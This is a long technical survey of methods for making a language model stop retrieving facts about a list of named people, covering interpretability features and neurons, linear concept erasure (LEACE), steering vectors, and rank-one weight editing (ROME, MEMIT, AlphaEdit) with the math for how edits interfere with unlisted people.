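The 34 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet came from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. The 2024 LessWrong post *i am the golden gate bridge* relays the finding that the Golden Gate Bridge feature lies near features for other places in San Francisco and California.

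Even a feature that responds to only one name may have little effect on the output. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 small, using sentences in which one of two people gives the other an object and the model must supply the recipient's name. The autoencoder produced 15 features that each strongly preferred one first name. The model's raw score for the correct name was on average 3.73 higher than its score for the wrong one, and removing a feature reduced this gap by about 0.7. With all 15 removed, the model was still correct on 98% of the sentences. When Munigety changed the wording or used new names, the features often responded as before, but their effect on the output weakened considerably.

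These were also features for first names, which many people share. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 that adds "John" to the model's output both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. They found that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, but "John" counts as one concept there, no matter how many people have the name.

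Much recent work on neurons is more optimistic. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated that about 90% of neurons in one open language model have a single main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. One of them, a "Trump neuron", responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. A threshold high enough to exclude the weak responses would also miss mentions of Trump that produce only a weak response.

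In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote a short description of what each neuron does. Another model could then use the description to predict, with 95% accuracy, whether the neuron would respond to a passage. However, the test compared passages that activate the neuron with random text, and a passage about Trump is much easier to distinguish from random text than from a passage about his children.

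A neuron can have one main function that other neurons share. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which have some connection to the fact. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found small groups of neurons, rather than single ones, handling steps such as getting from a city to its state. Larger models also use more neurons at a time. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that the largest Gemma 3 model must keep about twenty times as many neurons on each token as the smallest to leave its predictions almost unchanged. Suppressing one neuron per person may therefore leave other routes to the same knowledge.

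An operator who only needs detection and has labelled examples can probably do better by training a probe. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than trained classifiers.

### People the model barely knows

Most of this evidence concerns famous people and places. Yona and colleagues chose popular entities, and Sakata and colleagues dropped any entity with fewer than five mentions in their data. A retired judge who asks for erasure has probably appeared in far fewer texts than Barack Obama.

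In Cammarata's work on image models, smaller networks had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific cars. A language model may similarly have a neuron for Trump but only a general one for retired judges. No one has shown this for people, but it fits the idea that a model divides a category more finely when it has more capacity.

Models have a signal for whether they can recall a fact, but it isn't specific to any one person. In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) tested Gemma 2 on facts about football players, films, cities and songs. They labelled a fact "known" if the model ranked the correct answer near the top of its predictions and "forgotten" if it ranked the answer near the bottom. A single linear probe predicted the label with 82% accuracy, compared with 51% for guessing. They also describe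 earlier work by Ferrando and colleagues, who found a similar signal for whether a model knows an entity. An obscure judge would produce much the same reading as thousands of other obscure people, so neither signal could pick out the judge.

A probe might still detect the judge's name, since the activations carry some information about the tokens themselves. But it would then respond to anyone else with that name, and a text search could find the name without access to the model's activations.

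### Fifty detectors instead of one

Suppose the operator finds a usable direction w and threshold t for each person on the list. The combined test flags an activation h if w·h > t for at least one person. Each condition is linear, but no single hyperplane can reproduce the combined test. If the judge scores 1 on some direction, the chemist −1 and the unlisted brother 0, flagging the judge and the chemist but not the brother takes two thresholds.

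The union needs k directions and k thresholds. For 50 people and 4,096 dimensions, that is 204,850 stored numbers, compared with 4,097 for a single direction and threshold. The extra computation is trivial for a model with billions of weights. Finding the directions and setting the thresholds takes more work, because the operator needs enough varied mentions of each person and of the people most like them.

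In return, the detectors interfere with one another much less. In the earlier calculation with random vectors for a million people, a single summed direction left a gap of only about 0.2 between listed and unlisted scores. If the operator tests the 50 vectors separately, listed people score 1 on their own detectors, and the highest score by any unlisted person on any detector is only about 0.09. With 300 listed documents, where the sum failed, the highest unlisted score on separate detectors would still be about 0.09. But activations for real people can be much more alike than random vectors. If the brother's activation has a cosine of 0.8 with the judge's, he scores about 0.8 on the judge's detector, and the threshold has to be above his score but below those of the judge's own weakest mentions.

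False alarms accumulate as the list grows. If each of 50 detectors wrongly flags one unlisted person in 10,000, together they can flag up to one in 200, or 5,000 people out of a million. To keep the total to one in 1,000, each detector must wrongly flag no more than about one in 50,000. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence takes about 150,000 test mentions with no errors. Missed mentions don't accumulate this way. If every detector catches 90% of its own person's mentions, together they catch at least 90% of all mentions of listed people.

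Whether to join detectors with "or" also depends on what mistakes cost. Munigety compared several ways of combining monitors for GPT-2's errors, assuming a missed error costs $50 and a false alarm $0.42. When 2% of answers were wrong, a single monitor was cheapest. Joining monitors with "or" was best only when errors were more frequent.

A union of detectors is easier to update than a single probe. To add a fifty-first person, the operator adds one detector and leaves the other 50 unchanged, whereas a single probe's boundary may have to move for everyone. However, the union has no single direction that the operator could delete to erase the list label.

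## Removing or adding one direction for the whole list

To erase the label "on the list", an operator needs a single direction that carries the label for all 50 people. The natural choice is again the difference between the two groups' average activations. Deleting it hides the list from linear probes in a precise sense, but barely changes what distinguishes the judge or the chemist from everyone else.

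### Equal averages and linear guardedness

Activations *linearly guard* a label if no linear predictor can use them to predict the label with a lower average *loss* than the best constant guess. Loss is a number that grows as predictions get worse. In the running example, the best constant guess gives everyone a 5% chance of being on the list. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that activations linearly guard a label if and only if every group defined by the label has the same average activation.

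The first half follows from replacing each person's activation with the average for that person's group. This can't raise a linear predictor's average loss if the loss is convex, as the losses normally used to train probes are. If the two group averages are equal, everyone now has the same activation, so the predictor makes the same guess for everyone. The original predictor was therefore no better than a constant guess. For the second half, if the averages differ, adding a small weight along the difference to the best constant guess lowers the log loss, which most probes minimise.

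Their method, also called LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), makes the averages equal. For a yes/no label it replaces h with

h′ = h − s(h)δ, where s(h) = δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

δ is the listed average minus the unlisted average, μ is the average over everyone, and the matrix Σ records how much each entry of the activations varies and how the entries vary together. If Σ has no inverse, the method uses a pseudoinverse. The number s(h) measures how far h lies towards the list, and the method subtracts s(h) times δ from h. If activations vary equally in all directions, this is the ordinary projection from the first section, applied to h − μ. If they don't, LEACE in effect rescales them until they do, projects, and undoes the rescaling. Belrose and colleagues prove that no other method that multiplies h by a matrix and adds a constant can make the two averages equal with a smaller mean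 squared change.

Erasing a yes/no label requires removing one dimension, and erasing a label with 18 values, such as parts of speech, requires removing 17. An older method, iterative nullspace projection, repeatedly trains a probe and deletes its direction. On the same 18 labels it removed 360 dimensions, and a new probe could still do better than always guessing the most common label. Deleting a probe's direction usually leaves the groups with different average representations, so deleting the direction of even a good detector for the list probably won't erase the label.

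Removing one direction can be enough to stop linear classifiers from detecting a concept such as gender. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the vectors that BERT, an early language model, produced for short biographies. Linear classifiers could then predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

### What one direction contains for an arbitrary list

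Suppose the activations of n people are independent, with variance σ² in each of d dimensions. A typical person then lies at a distance of σ√d from the overall average. Averaging k people divides the variance by k, so the listed average has variance σ²/k in each dimension and the unlisted average has variance σ²/(n−k). The variance of the difference is the sum of the two. Adding this up over d dimensions and taking the square root gives the expected distance between the averages:

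σ√d × √(1/k + 1/(n−k)).

For 50 people out of 1,000, this is 0.15 of a typical person's distance, as given earlier, or about 9.3σ with 4,096 dimensions.

The judge's representation makes up one fiftieth of the listed average, so it scores about σ√(d/k), or 9σ, along the direction. Its total distance from the overall average is 64σ. Squared distances add up across perpendicular directions, so deleting this one removes about (9/64)², or 2%, of the judge's squared distance from the overall average. In general the share is about 1/k, so deleting the direction changes each member's representation less when the list is longer. The judge and the chemist have similar scores along the direction, so deleting it hardly changes the distance between them.

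The same direction works well for detecting who is on the list. Unlisted people score close to zero, with a standard deviation of σ. The highest score among the 950 unlisted people should be about 2.7σ and the lowest among the 50 listed people about 6.6σ, so a threshold can easily separate the two groups. This works because each listed person's share of the direction, though small, is large compared with the random scores of unlisted people.

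Real activations may vary mainly along far fewer directions. The table repeats the calculation for 100 effective dimensions.

| For 50 listed people out of 1,000 | 4,096 dimensions | 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Typical distance from the overall average | 64σ | 10σ |
| Distance between the two averages | 9.3σ | 1.5σ |
| Average score of a listed person | 8.8σ | 1.4σ |
| People on the wrong side of a threshold midway between the averages | fewer than 1 in 100,000 | about 23% |
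| Share of a listed person's squared distance removed | 1.9% | 2.9% |

With 100 dimensions, the direction is bad at both tasks. A midway threshold would miss about 12 of the 50 and wrongly flag more than 200 of the 950, while deleting the direction would still leave 97% of what distinguishes each member. (The share rises to 2.9% because any direction at all holds about 1% of the variation.)

Near neighbours make detection unreliable even in 4,096 dimensions. If the brother's activation has a cosine of 0.8 with the judge's, he scores about 6.6σ, the same as the lowest-scoring person on the list. Erasing the direction affects him little, since it removes only about 1% of his squared distance.

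When each person has one activation and there are fewer people than dimensions, LEACE can fit the labels exactly. It then moves the activations of all 50 listed people by the same vector, about 0.14 of a typical person's distance, and those of the unlisted people by less than 0.01. Because the 50 move together, the distances among them don't change.

When the target is a concept, the distance between the averages approaches a fixed, nonzero value as examples accumulate. Suppose a model places biology passages 10σ from other text on average. An estimate from 50 biology passages and 950 others has about 9.3σ of sampling error, but with 50,000 biology passages out of a million, the error falls to 0.3σ. For 50,000 people chosen at random from a million, the whole distance between the averages would be about 0.3σ. An arbitrary list has no underlying difference to estimate, so its average approaches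 everyone's as the list grows, as Orsingher and colleagues observed.

Later layers can also rebuild the label after an operator deletes it at one layer, because they receive each person's identity almost intact. Belrose and colleagues therefore tested *concept scrubbing*, which applies LEACE at every layer, refitting it each time to the activations changed by earlier edits. When they scrubbed parts of speech from the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Deleting random directions instead left the loss at 0.69, so the model evidently relied on parts of speech. An arbitrary list label doesn't help the model predict text, so scrubbing one should have an effect closer to that of deleting random directions. Belrose and colleagues asked for experiments on concepts much narrower than parts of speech.

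No one appears to have tested linear erasure on an arbitrary list of named people in a language model. The closest test of a projection comes from image classification. In *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2026) inserted a projection just before the last layer of a network trained on 100,000 small images in 200 classes. They fitted it to preserve as much variation as possible among the retained images and as little as possible among the forgotten ones. When the forget set was four whole classes, accuracy on the remaining classes was about one percentage point lower than that of a model retrained without those four.

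When the forget set was 1,000 images chosen at random, accuracy on new images was 68.1%, about seven points below the 75.0% achieved by retraining. Accuracy on the forgotten images fell from 99.8% to 83.0%, still above the retrained model's 76.0%. Fang and colleagues point out that random images overlap in content with the retained ones, which makes the two sets hard to separate. Their projection discards hundreds of dimensions, so these results don't indicate how much damage deleting one would do. But the same kind of method worked far better when the target was a concept than when it was an arbitrary list.

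### Predictors outside the guarantee

Linear guardedness limits how low a linear predictor's loss can go, but a predictor with high loss can still get most answers right. In the running example, with one activation per person, a hyperplane can still sort 999 of the 1,000 people correctly after erasure. It can't sort all 1,000, because the listed people would then have a higher average score than the unlisted people, and erasure makes those averages equal. The averages can be equal with only one error if one unlisted person falls extremely far on the listed side of the hyperplane. That error is large enough to make the predictor's loss worse than that of a constant guess.

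Erasure can reveal who is on the list. Before the edit, no exact linear relation connects 1,000 points in general position in 4,096 dimensions. The edit creates exactly one by making the average of the 50 listed points equal the average of the other 950. Anyone who obtained the 1,000 edited activations could solve for this relation and identify the 50 without any labels. This no longer works once the operator fits the edit to more activations than there are dimensions, for instance by using several mentions of every person.

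A classifier that chooses among many answers can recover the label too. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) describe four clusters of points at the corners of a square, with opposite corners sharing a label. Both labels have the same average, so no linear predictor beats a constant guess. A four-way linear classifier can still identify the corner, and the corner determines the label. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a yes/no classifier can't leak the label this way. For a list of people, the equivalent of the four-way classifier is a probe that identifies each of the 1,000 individuals. After erasure, such a probe would still recognise the chemist, and anyone with a copy of the list could check whether she is on it.

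The guarantee also holds only on the data used to fit the edit. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tested this with photographs of about 8,100 celebrities and four image models. The researchers used LEACE to erase attributes such as "smiling", then tried to recover them from photographs of people outside the fitting data. They measured recovery by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data and 0.538 to 0.554 on new people. A small neural network scored 0.863 to 0.903. LEACE therefore hid the attributes fairly well from linear probes but hardly at all from nonlinear ones.

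A second experiment by He and colleagues is relevant to lists whose members share a trait. They took a model's activations for 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital and used LEACE to erase whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for a collapsed lung. About 88% of the images with a tube also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker given both the edited activations and the diagnosis still detected tubes with an AUROC of 0.771, down from 0.870 before erasure. A simple audit would miss this leak, because the best attacker that saw only the edited activations had an AUROC of 0.804, which is lower than the 0.886 available from the diagnosis alone.

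Erasing the tube signal also lowered a linear probe's AUROC for detecting a collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731. He and colleagues prove that when the two labels are associated, any edit that equalises the overall averages and keeps a linear signal for the diagnosis must also leave a linear signal for the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Their variant of LEACE, which equalises the averages within each diagnosis instead, raised the probe's AUROC to 0.865 and left leakage within a diagnosis about the same, at 0.767.

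If 40 of the 50 people on a list are old and rich, erasing membership could similarly remove part of what the model represents about age and wealth, even for people not on the list. A random list avoids most of this damage because it isn't strongly associated with any trait, but membership can still be detected within subgroups. Suppose 25 of the 1,000 people are judges, and five of them are on the list. By the formula above, the averages of the listed and unlisted judges are about 32σ apart. Deleting the direction for the whole list reduces this only to about 31σ, so someone who knows which people are judges could train a probe on those 25 alone to identify the listed ones.

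Nonlinear erasure aims to close these gaps. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) tests a nonlinear method on benchmarks where the erased attributes are gender and race. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can stop every nonlinear predictor without destroying other information, unless we know in detail how the data was generated. An arbitrary list makes the problem harder, because a person's identity determines whether they are on it. To hide membership from every predictor, an edit would have to make the judge indistinguishable from people who aren't on the list, which amounts to erasing the judge's identity.

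### Erasing who each person is

LEACE can target identity directly if the operator gives each of the 50 people a separate label and labels everyone else "other". It then changes the activations along up to 50 dimensions so that the average for each of the 51 labels equals the overall average. After this change, no linear predictor can do better on the fitting data than a constant guess at which of the 50 people a sentence mentions.

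Unlisted people's activations also lose their components in those 50 dimensions. If activations vary equally in all directions, an unrelated person loses 50/d of their squared distance from the overall average, which is 1.2% with 4,096 dimensions but 50% with 100. The brother, whose cosine is 0.8, loses about 64% with 4,096 dimensions and 82% with 100. LEACE can adjust its readings to leave the brother's activation unchanged if he is in the fitting data and there are enough dimensions, but this doesn't protect a cousin who is missing from the data.

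In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) tested a similar case using audiobook recordings and a speech model called HuBERT. They fitted LEACE with a separate label for each of 40 speakers. On held-out audio from the same speakers, a linear probe could no longer tell the speakers apart, and information about the sounds being spoken survived. This is encouraging for lists, which need an edit that works on new material about the same people. But the held-out audio came from the same collection of recordings, and the experiment didn't test other recording conditions, such as phone calls or noisy rooms.

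Naowarat and colleagues then fitted LEACE to 40 speakers and tested it on 40 others. A probe could still identify the new speakers well above chance. The researchers count this as a failure because they wanted a general method for removing speaker identity. For a list, it is partly a success, since unlisted people are supposed to remain recognisable. The method and the model may affect how much information about unlisted speakers is removed. In *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023) found the main directions along which speakers varied in two other speech models. Deleting these directions also removed information about speakers who weren't in the fitting data.

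Deleting more dimensions is more likely to remove other information too. Naowarat and colleagues fitted LEACE to 1,172 speakers and let it delete up to 700 dimensions. As it deleted more, it removed more of the identity of new speakers, but the deleted dimensions also contained more information about speech sounds. In a separate test on BERT, erasing gender took one dimension and didn't change a probe's accuracy on professions, while erasing 28 professions made gender noticeably harder to detect.

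Even if the projection worked completely, it would not erase the model's knowledge. Like steering, it leaves the facts about the judge's career in the weights, and the model may retrieve them from other words in the sentence that the projection didn't change.

### Adding one vector to every activation

A steering vector can't erase the list label, because it moves every activation by the same amount. The differences between people don't change, so a probe works as well as before once its constant b is adjusted. Steering affects the output because later layers respond nonlinearly to the shifted activations. Orsingher and colleagues warn that steering people in the retain set distorts the model's information about them, and a fixed vector shifts their activations too.

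An operator might try to steer the model away from the 50 listed people by subtracting a vector equal to the listed average minus the unlisted average. This vector has a cosine of only about 0.14 with any one member's activation. Subtracting it would push every activation slightly away from all 50 people, whoever the text is about. A push strong enough to disrupt recall of the judge would have to be about seven times longer than one along the judge's own direction, and it would also apply to text about everyone else.

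Steering also has side effects when the target is an ordinary concept. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering towards one of 67 behaviours, such as concision or refusal, changed the others. They tested three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters on 96 prompts, and another language model scored each behaviour from 1 to 4. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and other behaviours showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while steering along random directions changed the scores by about 0.007.

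About 64% of the variation in these effects followed a single pattern, in which steering made answers either longer and more elaborate or shorter and plainer. Learned behaviour vectors seem to act on structure that the model uses widely. The average difference for an arbitrary list probably behaves more like a random direction, so it might have few side effects on traits like concision but also do little of what the operator wants. Ong and colleagues didn't measure knowledge of particular people, so the effect on the model's knowledge of the judge's brother remains unknown.

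Comparing vectors in advance predicts side effects poorly. Some researchers compute the cosine between a steering vector and the direction for something they want to protect, and treat a low value as a sign that steering is unlikely to harm it. In the tests by Ong and colleagues, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several alternative measures explained 23%. Part of the reason is that a similarity score is the same whichever of the two vectors is used for steering, while the side effects often differ. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made answers disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

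Estimating how a shift at one layer would change later layers, then applying probes to the result, gave a better forecast of side effects. For the larger side effects it flagged, this method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases. An operator could try the same method on unlisted people, but would need a probe for each person they wanted to protect.

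Some side effects come from associations a model picks up from its training text. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about an invented character called Ducky, who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. Training on the documents alone left both behaviours at or near zero. After further training on only the rubber-duck style, the models also began discouraging friendships. They also found that steering a model towards one behaviour could bring out the other, with no further training. Biographies of the judge that mention the brother might link the two men in a similar way, although the experiments tested only behaviours.

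## Editing weights one item at a time

Projection and steering leave the facts about the judge in the model's weights. An operator could instead change the weights, computing one edit for the judge and another for the chemist. Researchers developed this technique, *knowledge editing*, to correct outdated facts without retraining. Its equations also show how much an edit for one person changes what the model retrieves about another.

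### A layer as a memory

Each layer of a typical language model contains a feed-forward network with two weight matrices. The first matrix and a nonlinear function turn the activation into a list of neuron values, k. The second matrix, W, multiplies k to give a vector v = Wk, which the layer adds to the activation. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats W as a memory in which the *key* k identifies a subject, such as the judge, and the *value* v contains facts the model has learned about that subject.

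"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tests where GPT-2 XL looks up facts. The paper adds noise to the subject's name in prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then restores parts of the original computation. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation at the last token of the name, in a middle layer, recovered up to 8.7 points. At that token, feed-forward networks accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention, the part of a layer that copies information from earlier words, for up to 1.6.

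Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), therefore uses the neuron values at the last token of the name as the key. These values also depend on the words before the name, so ROME averages them over a set of short random openings. It then uses gradient descent to find a new value, v*, that makes the model give the desired answer, and calculates the change to W from an equation, with no further training. Meng and colleagues replaced one answer with another, but an operator could also look for a v* that makes the model answer "I don't know".

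### The ROME equation and its effect on other people

Let the columns of K be the keys already in the memory, and the columns of V their values. The derivation assumes that W minimises the squared error ‖WK − V‖², which implies that WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. ROME looks for a new matrix Ŵ that minimises the same error but also satisfies Ŵk* = v*, where k* is the judge's key. A vector of Lagrange multipliers, Λ, enforces this condition, and setting the derivative to zero gives

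ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ.

Subtracting the equation for W, and writing C for KKᵀ, gives (Ŵ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ. The new matrix is therefore

Ŵ = W + Λk*ᵀC⁻¹, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*),

where the value of Λ follows from the condition Ŵk* = v*. In practice, ROME estimates C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

Multiplying Ŵ by another person's key, k′, shows what happens to that person:

Ŵk′ = Wk′ + p(v* − Wk*), with p = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k′) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

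The edit adds the vector v* − Wk* to the judge's value and p times that vector to the other person's value. If p is zero, the other person's value doesn't change. In theory, an edit can therefore change only the judge's value without using any concept that separates the judge from everyone else.

Multiplying every key by C^(−1/2) gives the keys equal variance in every direction. The cosine between two rescaled keys is their *whitened similarity*, and it equals p when the keys have the same length. If the rescaled keys for the judge and the judge's brother have the same length and a whitened similarity of 0.3, changing the judge's value moves the brother's value 30% as far in the same direction.

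Whether the brother's answer changes depends on how confident the model was. Suppose the model prefers "lawyer" to "unknown" by 4 units of log-odds for both men, or about 55 to 1. If the edit moves the judge by 10 units, "unknown" wins by 6. The brother moves by 3 units, so the model still answers "lawyer", but the odds fall to less than 3 to 1. A second listed relative with the same overlap would tip the brother's answer to "unknown" as well. (This assumes that later layers pass the change on proportionally, which they do only roughly.)

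The fraction also depends on the lengths of the rescaled keys. If the brother's rescaled key were 1.5 times as long as the judge's, the brother would receive 45% of an edit to the judge, and the judge would receive 20% of an edit to the brother.

The same formula predicts when an edit will miss its own target. If the key for the chemist's maiden name has a p of 0.3 with the key for her married name, an edit to the married name produces only 30% of the change when a text uses the maiden name. Where the chemist and the dentist have identical activations, their keys are also identical, so no edit at that point can change one without changing the other.

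Edits also work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues point out that a model stores "the Space Needle is in Seattle" separately from "the landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle". Editing the judge's key may therefore leave the model able to name the judge when asked who presided over a particular trial.

### Overlapping keys and the Mayakovsky edit

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, extended the formula to a series of edits. Each edit adds its change, multiplied by its p, to every other person's value. If all keys were at right angles after whitening, every p would be zero and the edits would do no damage. Hu and colleagues argue that long series of edits fail because superposition makes the keys overlap.

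They measured p for every pair among 128 facts in eleven models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. The resulting 128 × 128 matrices should be zero off the diagonal, but all of them had nonzero entries there, in every layer. These entries were closer to zero in larger models. In the lowest layer of GPT-2 Small, the twentieth-highest overlap was 0.61. In GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, 14 entries were 1.00 and the next highest was 0.13. In Llama 3, keys were nearly at right angles to each other only after whitening, so the ordinary cosine between two keys is a poor guide to how much an edit to one will affect the other.

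One of the pairs at 1.00 was the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky. When Hu and colleagues edited that layer to change Mayakovsky's native language to French, the model also gave French as Bukovsky's native language. They attribute such overlaps to a close relationship between the subjects, who in this case were both native speakers of Russian.

The spelling of the names explains the pattern better. The 14 entries come from seven pairs, and the names in each pair end the same way, such as Pierre Trabaud and Patrick Rambaud, or Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. In most models, attention brings in earlier words before the feed-forward network computes its key. GPT-J runs the two in parallel, so its lowest feed-forward network receives only the last token of the name. Names that end in the same token therefore have identical keys in that layer, even if the subjects are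 unrelated. The judge and the judge's brother would have the same key in that layer too, because they share a surname.

Editors usually change weights a few layers higher, where keys also reflect the words before the last token. Llama 2 had separated the two Georgias by layer 8. But Hu and colleagues found overlaps between other subjects in the higher layers too, and these generally increased towards the top of the network.

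The random sample of 128 facts also provides little evidence about near neighbours, because it will rarely include two brothers or two people with the same name.

### How damage grows with the length of the list

Hu and colleagues describe the interference as growing in proportion to the number of edits, which is the worst case, where every edit shifts an unlisted person's value in the same direction. If the keys point in random directions, the shifts partly cancel, and their total after n edits is about √(n/m) times one full edit, where m is the number of entries in a key. GPT-J's keys have 16,384 entries, so 50 edits would shift an unlisted person's value by about 5% of a full edit, 1,000 edits by 25%, and 10,000 edits by 78%.

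A list whose members share a trait could do much more harm. Suppose an unlisted retired judge has an overlap p of 0.02 with each of 50 listed people, and every edit pushes towards "unknown". The 50 small shifts all point the same way, so they add up to one full edit, even though no single overlap would have looked worrying.

MEMIT, a later method from the group that developed ROME, edits many facts together. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, write its objective as finding the change Δ that minimises

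‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔK₀‖².

K₁ holds the keys to edit, V₁ their new values, and K₀ the keys to preserve, usually from 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Δ = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

This is a compromise between the two terms, so the edited people no longer receive exactly the value the operator chose. With one edit, the judge might receive 90% of the intended change. The brother would still receive p times as much as the judge, or 27% if p is 0.3. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. (Researchers use the same kind of least-squares edit to remove celebrities and artists from image generators.)

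Solving for everyone together lets the operator protect particular people. If the calculation includes the brother's key with his current value as its target, the edit can leave that value unchanged. The edit can then use only the part of the judge's key that differs from his, which makes the change to W larger by a factor of 1/√(1 − c²), where c is their whitened similarity. The change is only 5% larger at c = 0.3, but at c = 0.95 it is more than three times as large and is likely to have more effect on anyone outside the calculation, such as a cousin. At c = 1.00, no solution exists.

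In principle, this works for any list. If the keys are linearly independent, an equation can assign a separate value to each person, for up to as many people as a key has entries (14,336 in Llama 3 8B). The operator could therefore change the 50 and hold the other 950 fixed. Like a probe that fits every label, this solution may depend on differences between keys that vary from one sentence to the next.

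### What AlphaEdit protects

AlphaEdit tries to protect existing knowledge by projecting the weight change instead of balancing old facts against new ones. It computes a matrix P that removes the directions used by the sampled keys K₀, then adds ΔP to the weights W instead of the full change Δ. If PK₀ = 0, then (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, so the edit can't affect the sampled facts or any subject whose key is a linear combination of the sampled keys.

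The brother has no such guarantee if his key lies partly outside those directions. For a single edit, AlphaEdit's equation implies that he receives (k*ᵀPk′)/(k*ᵀPk*) of the change that the judge receives. This fraction depends only on the parts of their keys that remain after the projection. If both keys differ from the sample mainly because of the same rare surname, it could be close to one.

The guarantee is also only approximate for the sampled facts. With 100,000 keys and 14,336 dimensions, the keys normally have some component in every direction, so no direction is completely free. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a direction as free if the sample uses it very little, with an eigenvalue of K₀K₀ᵀ below 0.01. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) measured how much the sampled values changed over 2,000 edits to Llama 3. The error grew steadily and was often larger than MEMIT's.

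In practice the projection has very little effect. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *FisherEdit* that at the default setting it removed only a few dozen directions in one layer of Llama 3 8B. Switching it off barely changed the results in most of the settings they tested. Most of the protection came from a separate term that penalises large changes to the weights. Strengthening the projection preserved neighbouring facts better but caused many more edits to fail.

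That trade-off follows from the geometry. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains that the projection also weakens the edit if the target's key lies largely along heavily used directions. The judge's key presumably overlaps heavily with other lawyers' keys, so protecting all the shared directions would leave less of it for the edit to use.

### Testing edits on neighbours

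Meng and colleagues built a dataset called CounterFact, which tests whether editing a fact about one subject also changes the model's answers for other subjects that share the old answer. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model should still place other Seattle landmarks in Seattle. The model passes a test if it gives the old answer a higher probability than the new one. GPT-J passed 83.0% of these tests before editing, 78.9% after a single ROME edit, and 10.3% after ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact.

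One example edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. When ROME made the edit, the model still gave its original answer about another physicist, Robert Millikan, which wrongly described him as an astronomer. Two other editing methods changed that answer to say that Millikan was a medical scientist.

This test counts subjects as neighbours if they share an answer, but the formula predicts damage where keys overlap. The judge's brother would count as a neighbour because he is also a lawyer. The test would miss the dentist who shares the chemist's name, even though an edit to the chemist is more likely to affect him than to affect another chemist with a different name.

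The standard test prompts also leave out the edited subject. In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) made single edits to GPT-J with ROME, using 1,683 facts. They added two tests that mention the subject. One is a question about an unrelated property of the subject, such as the colour of the Eiffel Tower after an edit that moves it to New York. The other is a statement of the edited fact followed by a question about a neighbour, such as the location of the Louvre.

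| Test on GPT-J | Failures before editing | Failures after one ROME edit |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour alone | 18% | 21% |
| Neighbour, after a sentence stating the edited fact | 38% | 70% |
| Unrelated property of the edited subject | 20% | 88% |

The interference formula can't predict these failures, because it describes only what one layer retrieves for each key. The Louvre's value may hardly change, but later layers copy the edited value from the Eiffel Tower, which is in the same sentence, when they predict the answer. Wang and colleagues found that failures were more common when attention to the edited name had increased more, and that restoring the original attention weights greatly reduced the failures. An article that names both the judge and the brother could therefore produce wrong answers about the brother even if the two people's keys don't overlap.

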